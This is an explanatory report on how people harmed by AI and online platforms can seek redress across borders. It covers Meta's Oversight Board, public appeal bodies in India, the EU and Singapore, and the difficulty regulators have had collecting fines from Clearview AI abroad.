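South Africa's class actions show that a group of claimants can include people living in other countries. In 2019, a court approved a settlement worth about 5 billion rand for gold miners with lung disease, including men who had returned to neighbouring countries such as Lesotho and Mozambique. The mining companies they sued had operations in South Africa, so a court there could make them pay.

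## Ombudsmen and appeal bodies: Meta's Oversight Board and its public counterparts

The lawsuits over Grok in Amsterdam and California leave out most people who live in other countries. An ombudsman can be easier to reach than a court, and can investigate a complaint and tell the organisation at fault how to put things right. Sweden created the office in 1809 to supervise public officials, and many national ombudsmen still deal only with public bodies. Kenya's Commission on Administrative Justice, for example, takes complaints about ministries but not about Meta.

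Some ombudsmen cover private companies. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can tell a bank to compensate a customer, and the bank must pay if the customer accepts the decision. Banks cooperate because they need permission to do business in Britain. The operator of a chatbot or image generator usually needs no such permission, so an ombudsman has less to threaten it with.

Four features of an ombudsman matter most in a complaint against a foreign operator. Access should be free and should not require a lawyer. The ombudsman needs the power to obtain records, since the operator holds most of the evidence. Binding decisions are more useful than advice, which the operator can ignore. The ombudsman should also be able to investigate problems beyond the single complaint, because otherwise even a successful complainant gets a remedy only for their own case.

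Meta's Oversight Board has some of these features and takes appeals from Facebook, Instagram and Threads users around the world. Meta announced the Board in 2018, and the Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* describes the Board's members as prominent people, including academics, media veterans and civil society figures.

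### From an appeal to a recommendation

Users must exhaust Meta's own appeals process before they can ask the Oversight Board to review a decision (Oversight Board, 2024). They can ask the Board to review Meta's decision to remove their own post or to leave up a post they reported, even if they are not the person pictured in it. But the process begins with a report to Meta, so a harmed person without an account may have to rely on a friend who has one.

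The Board chooses which appeals to hear. Its members put questions to Meta, invite comments from the public and judge whether the company followed its own rules, values and human rights commitments. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, they issue three types of decision:

- standard decisions, which review a post in depth and include recommendations
- summary decisions, which cover posts on which Meta changed its mind after the Board selected the case
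- expedited decisions, which deal with urgent situations, normally within 30 days.

All three bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law. They settle only whether a post stays up, comes down or gets a warning screen, and the person harmed receives no money.

The Board can order Meta to fix an individual case, but it can only recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta has to respond publicly to a recommendation within 60 days and can refuse it.

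The Oversight Board has no legal power to seize records. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its December 2025 review of its first five years, the Board says it relies on Meta to answer its questions and "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Users gave their own region when they appealed:

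| Region | Share of appeals in 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 33% |
| Europe | 25% |
| Asia Pacific and Oceania | 14% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 12% |
| Central and South Asia | 7% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3% |

Sub-Saharan Africa produced far fewer appeals to the Oversight Board than its share of the world's population, about 15 per cent, would suggest. This is partly because fewer people there use Facebook. Language may be another reason. The Board's website is available in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish, but not in Swahili, Hausa or Amharic. The Board has translated some decisions into other languages.

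In the same year the Board issued 65 decisions (32 standard, 31 summary and two expedited), or about one for every 8,600 appeals. The annual report does not give the total number of Meta decisions the Board overturned. But the Board issues a summary decision only when Meta has reversed its original decision, so Meta did this in at least 31 of the 65 cases. In these cases, the Board's selection of the post was enough to get Meta to review it properly.

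### The report from India that nobody read

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) shows how much the Board's choice of cases can matter. An Instagram account that shared only AI-made or altered pictures of Indian women posted a nude image resembling an Indian public figure. A user reported the image as pornography. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's software closed it. The user appealed to Meta, and the software closed the appeal too.

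The user then appealed to the Board. Once the Board selected the case, Meta decided it had made a mistake and removed the image. Meta later disabled the account.

The Board considered this alongside an AI-made nude of an American public figure on Facebook. Meta's software had removed the American picture automatically because Meta had already added the digital fingerprint of an identical one to a "bank" it uses to block copies. Meta added the Indian picture to the bank only after the Board asked why it had not done so. Meta said it had relied on news reports to decide that the American picture was spreading, and that there had been no such reports about the Indian one.

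This is worrying for people who aren't famous. Journalists are unlikely to write about pictures of them, so these people have to find and report every copy themselves.

In July 2024 the Board ruled that neither picture should be allowed on Meta's services and made four recommendations. Meta's rule banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop" as a form of bullying. The Board wanted Meta to move the rule into its policy on sexual exploitation, replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual", and replace "photoshop" with a term that clearly covers AI. It also wanted Meta to treat signs that a sexual picture was made with AI as evidence that the person shown had not consented. The RATI Foundation, an Indian charity that helps victims get such pictures removed, told the Board that it had never heard of the photoshop rule.

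None of the four recommendations dealt with automatic closure, even though it had twice stopped the Indian user's complaint. Meta told the Board that its software could close any report, except one about child sexual abuse material, if it detected no high likelihood of a violation and nobody reviewed the report in time. The Board thought this could seriously affect people's rights but said it did not have enough information about the practice across Meta's policies to recommend a change. Meta had answered all 13 of the Board's questions in the case. An ombudsman with the power to inspect Meta's records could have found how many reports the software closed, in which languages and countries, and how many of them were justified.

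### The same problem two years later

In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, of a woman adjusting a tight dress. Her underwear was visible in a few frames. Two users reported the video, but Meta did not prioritise either report for human review. One of the users, who said the woman was a friend and had not consented, appealed to Meta, but nobody reviewed the appeal either.

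The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a June 2026 decision, involved users in Colombia, Mexico and Peru. When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists left the video up and restricted it to adults. They said they had no indication that the woman in the video was a real person, because she had not reported it herself. She had already closed her account. About nine months after the video went up, the Board ordered Meta to remove it.

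The Board also found that Meta had "not meaningfully implemented" the three 2024 recommendations about the wording and placement of the photoshop rule. Meta had extended its sexual exploitation policy to AI-generated images in October 2025 and considered the first recommendation complete. The Board disagreed because the old rule was still in the bullying policy. Meta was still working on replacing the word "photoshop" and did not expect to replace "derogatory". It had also not accepted that AI generation is itself a sign that the person did not consent.

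Meta had a special form for reporting intimate images, with a separate option for deepfakes, but only residents of Texas and Florida could use it. Meta said it was extending the form to the rest of the United States. The Board asked for a deepfake category in the ordinary reporting forms worldwide, and for a way for trusted friends or relatives to report on a victim's behalf. These changes would help victims in places such as Lima or Nairobi more than another ruling on a single video would.

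### The post about the Ethiopian war

The Board's 2021 decision on Ethiopia led to a much larger request. In late July, a Facebook user claimed in an Amharic post that the Tigray People's Liberation Front had killed and raped people in Raya Kobo, a town in the Amhara region, with help from Tigrayan civilians. Meta removed the post as hate speech. After the user appealed to the Board, Meta decided the removal had been a mistake and restored the post. In December the Board upheld the original removal, so Meta had to take the post down again, according to the Board.

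In *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo*, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta commission an independent assessment of how people had used Facebook and Instagram to spread hate speech and unverified rumours in Ethiopia. The Board wanted the assessment to cover Meta's ability to moderate Ethiopian languages, be finished within six months and be published in full. The decision came about six weeks after the murder of Professor Meareg, which led to the Ethiopian petition in Nairobi.

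Meta replied in January 2022 that not all of this "may be feasible in terms of timing, data science or approach" (Culliford, 2022). According to the Oversight Board's *Hotel in Ethiopia* (2024), Meta then described the assessment as work it already did, but published nothing to demonstrate this.

A published assessment would probably have helped the petitioners in Nairobi, who filed a year after the decision and still have little evidence from inside the company. It could also have shown whether Meta's recommender system spread the rumours, which a ruling on one post could not establish.

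### How many recommendations Meta has carried out

The Board's data team tracks its recommendations and asks Meta for proof that it has carried them out. These were the results in August 2025:

| Status according to the Board | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
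| Meta says it has done this or already does it, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 |

The Board's annual report puts the share of recommendations that Meta has implemented, is working on or describes as existing work at 74 per cent, although the first four rows of the table add up to 77 per cent of the total. The five-year review says that Meta "has implemented 75%", but in the table, published information shows full implementation of only 19 per cent, or 34 per cent including partial implementation. The 75 per cent figure also counts answers like the one Meta gave about Ethiopia.

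By Meta's own count, it had responded to 326 recommendations from the Board by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Meta can mark a recommendation "complete" after carrying out only part of it. For example, the Board had asked for figures on account restrictions in every region and country. In the report's appendix, Meta cites the figures it publishes for EU member states under EU law and treats the recommendation as complete. Researchers in Kenya still have no equivalent figures for their country.

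Some recommendations have led to measurable changes. Meta began labelling AI-made and altered content in May 2024 after a case about an edited video of President Biden. After a case about gang violence in Haiti, it responded faster to its "trusted partners", organisations in 113 countries that can flag dangerous posts directly. Meta resolved 81 per cent of their cases within five days of escalation in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69 per cent two years earlier, although it received four times as much content from them. The figures come from Meta and do not show how often it agreed with the partners. Still, a harmed person who knows one of these organisations probably has a better chance of reaching a human reviewer than someone using the ordinary form.

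### Meta's money and the Board's small caseload

Critics object that Meta funds the Board. Meta added $30 million to the Board's trust in 2024 and has since promised an undisclosed amount to keep it running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The Board replies that the trust is irrevocable, that its members serve fixed terms and that Meta cannot take back money if it dislikes a decision.

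These safeguards protect the Board from punishment for any one ruling, but Meta could still stop funding it when the current money runs out. The Board's decisions show little sign of deference to Meta, and in June 2026 it publicly accused the company of neglecting its recommendations. The bigger weakness is that Meta can ignore such criticism and keep its existing rule.

The Board responds to criticism of its small caseload by saying that each decision defends a principle as well as a post, and that its recommendations improve the rules for billions of users. This is reasonable for an appeal body that could never read half a million cases. But it works only if Meta carries out the recommendations, and it gives no redress to the thousands of people whose appeals are not among the 65 the Board selects, who could include a woman with an intimate picture online.

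No other social network has joined the Board or set up an equivalent, although the Board hoped some would. The women whose photos Grok altered on X to remove their clothing had no such body to appeal to.

### Public appeal bodies in India, the European Union and Singapore

Governments have created appeal bodies that cover many companies, but most of these are harder to use from abroad:

| Body | Who can complain | Effect of its decisions |
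|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Users of Meta's networks worldwide | Binding on the post, advisory on Meta's rules |
| India's Grievance Appellate Committees | Anyone dissatisfied with a platform's grievance officer | Binding on the platform |
| EU-certified dispute bodies | People and organisations in the EU | Advisory |
| Singapore's Online Safety Commission | Citizens, permanent residents and people with a specified link to Singapore | Binding, with penalties for disobedience |

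India opened three Grievance Appellate Committees in March 2023. Platforms of any size must appoint a grievance officer to receive complaints, and anyone who disagrees with the officer's decision has 30 days to appeal online. The committees aim to decide within another 30 days. A platform that ignores the committees risks losing its legal protection for what users post. The woman in Ahmedabad could appeal if a social network refused to remove the fake nudes of her. But she could not use the committees effectively against the anonymous company behind the image tool, because it is unlikely to have a grievance officer.

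The Indian rules do not expressly limit appeals to residents, so a woman in Nepal could try to appeal over a picture circulating in India. The main objection to the committees is that the central government appoints their members. The government also asks platforms to remove posts, so it is doubtful that the committees would rule fairly on a removal it wanted.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with platforms to private bodies that national regulators have certified. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and platforms cover most of the cost. The bodies normally have 90 days to decide. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions.

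One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, began with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, though it insists that it is independent of Meta, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes received between April 2025 and March 2026, of which more than half were eligible. Where the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of cases, and in 63 per cent of those about potentially harmful posts that a platform had left up. These are the centre's own figures, and they count its decisions, not the posts that platforms then removed.

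Appeals Centre Europe handles far more cases than the Oversight Board, but it has trouble getting evidence. RTÉ reports that platforms were unable or unwilling to share the content behind most account suspensions in Ireland, so the centre decided many of those disputes in the user's favour by default. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2025) records that it overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of the roughly 1,500 disputes it decided in its first ten months, but that share may include default decisions. A user who wins by default has no assurance that the platform will act on the decision.

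If two Kenyan sisters, one living in Berlin and the other in Nairobi, reported the same picture, only the sister in Berlin could take a dispute to the centre.

Singapore has given its commission the strongest powers. Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act in November 2025, and the government planned to open the commission in the first half of 2026. It was to start with harms such as harassment, stalking and intimate image abuse, and add others later. The commission can order the poster or the platform to take content down. If a foreign platform disobeys, the commission can have internet providers block the service or app stores remove the app. It can also seek identifying information about an anonymous poster, which a victim would need to sue.

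These powers could work well against an operator with no office in Singapore if it wants to keep its customers there. They do not help a woman in Jakarta who has no link to Singapore, even if the same picture on the same service harms her.

### Complaints about chatbots and other AI models

These bodies mainly review what people post on online services. In September 2026, for example, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake video of a British local politician that contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). The Board could act because somebody had posted the video on Facebook. It would not normally hear a complaint about a false accusation a chatbot made in a private conversation, and it has no power over OpenAI or xAI.

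The Board has said it will examine how companies build chatbots and AI agents, and it has published a report on how language models treat political speech. This work may influence companies, but it does not give a person like Arve Hjalmar Holmen anywhere to send a complaint.

Ordinary ombudsmen can consider complaints about AI when an organisation they oversee uses it. For example, a British customer refused a loan by a bank's software can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but the remedy would come from the bank, not the company that built the model. The EU's AI Act lets people complain to a national authority if they believe a company has broken the act. That authority enforces the law but does not have to resolve the complainant's own dispute.

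An ombudsman specifically for AI still appears to be a proposal. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested that the government explore one. The ombudsman would help individuals settle complaints and tell regulators what it learned, so that repeated complaints about one system could lead to that system being fixed.

Such an ombudsman would need more technical help than the Oversight Board, because a chatbot's answers vary. The ombudsman would have to obtain the operator's logs, identify the version of the model and repeat the question many times. It would also need a way to make a foreign operator cooperate. Singapore can put pressure on a company by threatening to block its service, because customers there are valuable, but a company might leave a poorer country rather than comply, as Meta threatened to do in Nigeria.

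## Enforcing a decision abroad: regulators against Clearview AI

An authority can win a case against a foreign company and still collect nothing. Between February 2022 and May 2024, data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed fines and penalties totalling €95.7 million on Clearview AI, a New York company that sells face searches to police. Clearview does not appear to have paid any of it or obeyed the orders to delete photographs of people in those countries.

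### How Clearview collects faces

Clearview uses programs called crawlers to copy pictures of faces from public websites. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025) explains that Clearview's software maps each face and stores it as a facial vector, a list of numbers that describes the face. When a customer uploads a photograph of an unknown person, the software returns the stored pictures with the most similar vectors.

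Clearview also keeps a link to each picture's source, according to IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine on Clearview AI*. The American appeals judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re: Clearview AI*, points out that the linked pages can reveal a person's identity, relationships, politics and religion. The database grew from about three billion images in early 2020 to more than 30 billion by 2024, according to Hunton's *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI 30.5 Million Euros*.

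A woman in Athens could be in Clearview's database because a friend posted wedding photos. She never agreed to any terms with Clearview, so no clause limits where she can sue, but she has little reason to suspect that the company has images of her face.

Deleting her pictures is difficult. Clearview could find them if she sent it a photograph, but it would then have to keep some record of her face to recognise and reject copies its crawlers found later. To delete the pictures of everyone in Greece, it would have to know who lives there, which a picture rarely shows. Clearview told a British court in October 2026 that a deletion order could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

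### The European decisions

These are the main decisions:

| Country | Date | Fine or penalty | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete, appoint an EU representative |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million | Stop collecting, delete |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting without a legal basis, delete |
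| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million | Penalty for ignoring the first order |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data, appoint an EU representative |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop, or pay up to €5.1 million more |

Individuals helped to start some of these cases at little cost. Italy's authority received four complaints and two alerts from organisations, according to *Facial recognition* (2022), a summary published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Complaints from individuals also contributed to the Dutch investigation, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

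The Austrian decision gave one person a remedy. A lawyer at noyb, which published the decision, objected in IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing* that everyone else in Austria was probably in the same position, yet Clearview's conduct seemed to be "only considered illegal if you complain".

France's data protection authority gave Clearview two months to prove that it had obeyed the authority's order, but the company sent nothing, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). The authority had threatened a penalty of €100,000 a day. A daily penalty is effective against a company that expects to have to pay eventually, but Clearview had little reason to expect that.

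In April 2025, three years after Italy's decision, Clearview had not paid the fine and the data was still on its servers. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian authority, was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify the company officially. According to CyberInsider, by October 2025 Clearview had not paid the fines or stopped processing Europeans' data in any of the cases outside Britain. Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview in 2021 to delete Australians' images, but announced in August 2024 that it would take no further action.

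### Clearview's argument that European law does not apply

Clearview's co-founder Hoan Ton-That told the news agency AFP that the company had no clients or premises in France and was not subject to EU rules, according to SecurityWeek. Tech Monitor reported that the company dismissed the Dutch decision as "unlawful, devoid of due process" and unenforceable. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* explains that Clearview never filed an objection with the Dutch authority and so lost its right to appeal against the fine. Losing that right made little difference to the company, because nobody can collect the fine.

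Clearview did appeal in Britain. After leaving the EU, Britain kept the GDPR's rules on foreign companies, which cover data processing related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. Clearview argues that it does not monitor anyone, and that British law should not regulate a service that foreign states use for policing and national security.

On 17 October 2023 the first tribunal accepted the argument about foreign states and ruled that the regulator had no power to fine Clearview £7,552,800, according to Clifford Chance's *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring* (2025). The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. Williams and the two other judges held that monitoring can include automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use, even if no human is watching. They also held that the law covers a company whose processing relates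 to monitoring by its customers, and that serving foreign police does not exempt it.

Clearview obtained permission to appeal that December, according to the British regulator's statement *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that the campaign group Privacy International told the judges that Clearview must lose if it does any monitoring itself, because it claims no immunity for its own activities. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

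Clearview has a point that a British deletion order would affect what American police can search. But if selling to foreign governments were enough to escape the law, a company could collect anyone's data as long as it sold only to governments outside that person's country.

If the regulator wins on jurisdiction, the first tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law, and the regulator cannot collect the fine until the appeals end. The parties have spent more than four years on jurisdiction. *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal* (Crane, 2026) lists three barristers for each side at the latest hearing. Kenya's data-protection authority would struggle to pay for a case like this.

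### Pursuing the managers

Because Clearview ignored the fines, the Dutch authority said in September 2024 that it would investigate whether it could fine the company's directors personally. It argued that directors are liable if they know about a violation and have the authority to stop it but do nothing.

noyb took this further on 28 October 2025 with a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose Clearview's executives to prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add penalties of their own, and Austria has made some data-protection violations a crime, as CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* explains.

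Neither attempt appears to have led to a penalty. The United States would be unlikely to extradite an executive for something that is not also a crime there. An Austrian warrant could still make travel to Europe risky for an executive, a personal risk that a fine on the company does not create.

### The American settlement

American claimants had the advantage of suing Clearview where it has its offices and money. They also had an unusually strong statute in Illinois, which allows $1,000 for each negligent violation of its rules on biometric data and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In May 2022 Clearview settled a case under that law with the American Civil Liberties Union, agreeing to let Illinois residents opt out and to stop giving private companies access to its database unless Clearview complied with the Illinois law. It later extended the opt-out to residents of some other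 states whose laws required it.

A separate group of class actions sought money, but a retired judge who mediated said Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The lawyers therefore agreed on a payment equal to a 23 per cent stake in the company. The stake was worth about $51.75 million, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the Northern District of Illinois' March 2025 decision approving the deal. The class would be paid if Clearview went public or was sold, or a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the approval.

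The lawyers' share was 39.1 per cent, which would have left about $31.5 million. If ten million people had claimed equal shares, each would have received about $3. But Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and most other Americans one.

The class covered only people who had lived in the United States at some point since July 2017. The woman in Athens would have received nothing, although Clearview may have collected her picture in the same way.

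The agreement did not require Clearview to change its service either. Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented two objectors, argued that the deal effectively made class members endorse the activity they were suing over, since they would earn more if Clearview did well. None of the eight original class representatives had accepted the deal, and the class's lawyers had replaced them.

On 13 July 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the approval of the settlement. Hamilton, who wrote the opinion, objected that nobody had negotiated for the people who would get only one share, though he saw nothing inherently wrong with paying victims through a stake. The case has returned to the trial court, so the settlement has paid nobody. A separate California lawsuit was due to reach a jury in March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

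The alternative to the stake could have been worse, because secured lenders would be paid first if Clearview went bankrupt. Futurism reported that the chatbot company Character.AI, which had faced lawsuits over the deaths of under-age users, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Anyone with an unpaid claim against it faced the same risk that little would be left.

### Why one country seldom collects another's fines

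Scorza hoped that an American judge would order Clearview to cooperate once it had received official notice. That seems optimistic, because American courts have refused to enforce foreign penalties for two centuries. In 1825 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". A government that imposes a fine is using its power to punish, and judges do not want to decide which foreign governments deserve help in using that power.

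In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court distinguished foreign laws meant to punish a public wrong from those meant to give an injured person a private remedy. A data-protection fine goes to the state, so it looks like punishment. Many other countries also refuse to enforce foreign penalties unless a treaty provides otherwise, and Scorza complained that he had no such treaty to use. The Federal Trade Commission can help foreign authorities investigate a company, but it does not collect their fines.

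### Recognition of private judgments

A person who wins compensation in her own country's courts is better placed than a regulator to enforce the decision in the United States, because she is collecting a private debt. No treaty requires American courts to recognise her judgment, so state law applies. California, New York and many other states have adopted versions of a uniform act under which a court normally recognises a final foreign judgment for money without retrying the case.

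The court must refuse to enforce the judgment if the foreign legal system lacks impartial courts or if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the company. It may refuse if the company was not notified in time to defend itself, if the judgment conflicts with American public policy, or if the parties had agreed to settle the dispute elsewhere. Meta could therefore raise its forum clause again in California after losing in Kenya. The uniform act also covers only money judgments, so the Ethiopian petitioners could not use it to enforce an order to change Facebook's ranking.

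The penalties in the Amsterdam order against xAI might be collectible. They are meant to make xAI comply, but they go to Offlimits rather than the state. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a similar French award of €2 million, over copied photographs of Picasso's work, was not a fine or penalty because it gave a private claimant a remedy.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention was supposed to make recognition across borders more predictable. It took effect in September 2023 between Ukraine and most EU countries, and Britain joined in 2025. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Even between member countries, it would do little for most people harmed by AI:

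- It covers civil and commercial judgments but excludes administrative matters, so it does not help regulators collect fines.
- It expressly excludes defamation and privacy. That rules out a judgment over a chatbot's false accusation and probably many over intimate deepfakes or scraped faces, though the convention does not define privacy.
- For death or physical injury, it offers a ground for recognition where the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country of the court. An operator that makes all its decisions in California could argue that nothing it did happened in the victim's country.

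Defamation claimants face another obstacle in the United States, the SPEECH Act of 2010. It bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law, or the defendant would also have lost under American law. A judgment against an online service must also be consistent with Section 230. The claimant has to prove that these conditions are met, and if she fails she normally pays the company's legal fees.

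If Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, had sued OpenAI in Australia and won, he might have been unable to collect in California, because Australian law did not require him to prove that the company was at fault. Calling such a claim a data-protection claim may not help, since the US SPEECH Act, which limits enforcement of foreign defamation judgments, also covers similar claims over false statements that harm a person's reputation or cause emotional distress.

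### What a country can use against an operator with no local assets

A government that cannot reach the operator can still act against things the operator needs inside the country. The simplest way is to block the service. Southeast Asian countries got promises from X by blocking Grok. Blocking would not affect Clearview, because it has no public users in Europe.

Regulators can apply similar pressure through app stores, because Apple and Google do business in most countries. In February 2025 the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea after the data-protection authority found problems with how the company handled personal data. People could still use the chatbot on its website. Downloads resumed in April, after the company revised its privacy policy.

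Some operators' owners also control other companies with assets in the country. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for defying its orders and took about $3.3 million from the Brazilian accounts of X and Starlink, a satellite internet company also controlled by Elon Musk. X paid its remaining fines, appointed a legal representative and returned that October. Brazil could do this because it was a large market for both companies, an advantage Nigeria also had against Meta.

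Payments are harder for one country to control. Norway forbids its banks to process payments to foreign gambling companies, and it could do the same for payments to a "nudifier". But customers could pay in cryptocurrency, and a domestic ban does not affect customers elsewhere. Visa and Mastercard can affect a company's income worldwide. In December 2020, after a newspaper column about abuse videos on Pornhub, they stopped processing payments on the site without a court order, and it removed most of its videos within days.

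Regulators can more easily reach Clearview's customers when they are in the same country. Sweden fined its police authority 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview. The Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organisations may not use the service, as Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach* reported. These measures can keep Clearview out of a market, but they do not make it delete anyone's photograph, because its revenue comes from American customers.

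A small country has the legal power to take most of these measures, but an operator may not care. Kenya could stop Worldcoin because the company needed to scan Kenyans in person. A chatbot company with few paying customers in Malawi would lose almost nothing if the government blocked it, and the block would deprive Malawians of the chatbot.

A small country has more influence when its own government is the customer. A ministry buying a face-recognition system can require the seller to accept the jurisdiction of the local courts, appoint a representative who can receive legal papers, and leave a deposit in a local bank. It has to set these terms before signing the contract, and the deposit would not help anyone harmed by a different company.

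## How the routes compare for a claimant with little money

Several of the routes cost almost nothing to start, but no harmed person in the cases below appears to have received money from the operator.

| Route and case | Who could file | Cost and outside help | Time to a decision | Remedy so far | Does a decision bind the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local court: Ethiopian petition against Meta in Kenya | Anyone claiming a rights violation, and organisations | Kenyan lawyers and a donor-funded British non-profit | About 28 months, on whether the case could continue | None after almost four years | Yes, but perhaps only with an American court's help |
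| Home court: Rohingya refugees against Meta | Refugees living in the United States | Lawyers bringing a class action | Over four years to lose the appeal | None | Yes |
| Data-protection law: iris scans in Kenya | People scanned could complain, and organisations could sue | Five organisations, which paid their own costs | 21 months in court | Deletion, confirmed after 29 months | Yes |
| Correcting a chatbot: Holmen and OpenAI | The person described | Free to file, with noyb's lawyers | None after 20 months | None from the regulator, though web search stopped the accusation | Yes |
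| Report to a platform: Grok's pictures on X | People who found a picture | Free | Unpredictable | Removal of some pictures | No, the platform decides |
| Collective action: Offlimits in Amsterdam | An organisation, without naming victims | Support from a Dutch victims' fund | 30 days after the summons | A ban protecting Dutch residents | Yes, with penalties |
| Collective action: proposed class in California | People depicted, for others in the United States | A private law firm | About eight months, on where to hear the case | None | Yes |
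| Appeal body: Meta's Oversight Board | Users of Meta's networks | Free | About nine months for one video | Removal of the video | On the post, but not on Meta's rules |
| Enforcement abroad: Clearview AI | People in the regulator's country | Free to complainants | Britain's 2022 fine is still under appeal | No fines collected | In law, but Clearview has ignored most decisions |

### What separates the cases

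A company's local office helps a claimant most at the start of a case. Kenyan judges could examine conduct inside the country because the review centre was in Nairobi, and Worldcoin had to send people and equipment to Kenya to scan eyes. Clearview has no assets in Europe for a court to seize.

A law that specifically covers what the company did also helps a claimant. Kenya's data-protection law requires a risk assessment before a company processes sensitive data, so the judge in the Worldcoin case could check whether the companies had done a proper one. The Rohingya refugees had to fit their claim into general negligence and product law, and it then failed under Section 230.

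Every lawsuit in the table, and Holmen's complaint too, had lawyers or an organisation able to keep going without an early result.

Evidence costs least when a screenshot captures the harm. For example, a woman can show a judge the picture Grok made of her. Abrham Meareg has the posts about his father, but he can't use a screenshot to prove why Facebook showed them to other people.

A large market gives a government something to bargain with when its courts cannot reach the operator, as Indonesia found when it blocked Grok.

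*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found that having one of these advantages does not make up for lacking another. The study covered 43 disputes in which people made specific demands over an AI system, drawn from an incident database, earlier research and the news. A strong coalition, for example, could not replace an enforceable law. Proof of who caused the harm mattered most early on. Enforcement mattered most after a win, and this was the stage at which the European regulators had trouble with Clearview.

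Four of the 43 disputes ended in the year they began, including one over the algorithm that set British school-leavers' exam grades in 2020. In each, the harm was immediate, one institution had clearly caused it, and a cheap alternative existed. All four institutions were also in the same country as the people who complained, an advantage that someone harmed by a foreign operator does not have.

### Refusals that nobody explains

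Suppose a woman in Kampala applies for a loan through an app, and the lender buys its credit scores from a company abroad. The lender rejects her application without giving a reason. She has no harmful post to report, and the Oversight Board does not deal with loans. She could join a collective action only if somebody had already noticed a pattern in the refusals. If she complains about the lender, it can blame the score, and the scoring company can say that the lender made the decision.

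Workday, an American software company, made the second of those arguments when job applicants alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The court rejected the argument, but Pi and colleagues still list the case as unresolved, partly because the alleged harm was spread across thousands of applicants and many employers.

Some countries have created rights for people in this position. Ethiopia's 2024 data-protection law lets people contest a decision made solely by automated means and ask for a human to intervene, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026). A 2025 code in the Kyrgyz Republic lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or court. South Korea's AI law covers activity abroad that affects its market or users, which could include a foreign hiring tool used on Korean applicants,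 according to Littler's *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*.

These rights help only people who know or suspect that software made the decision. A lender might also avoid the Ethiopian rule by having a clerk approve each refusal, since the decision would no longer be solely automated.

The routes also work badly for small harms to many people. If a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice in Hausa than in English, few users will notice, and no single user is likely to have a loss worth suing over.

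### What the Global Index found about redress

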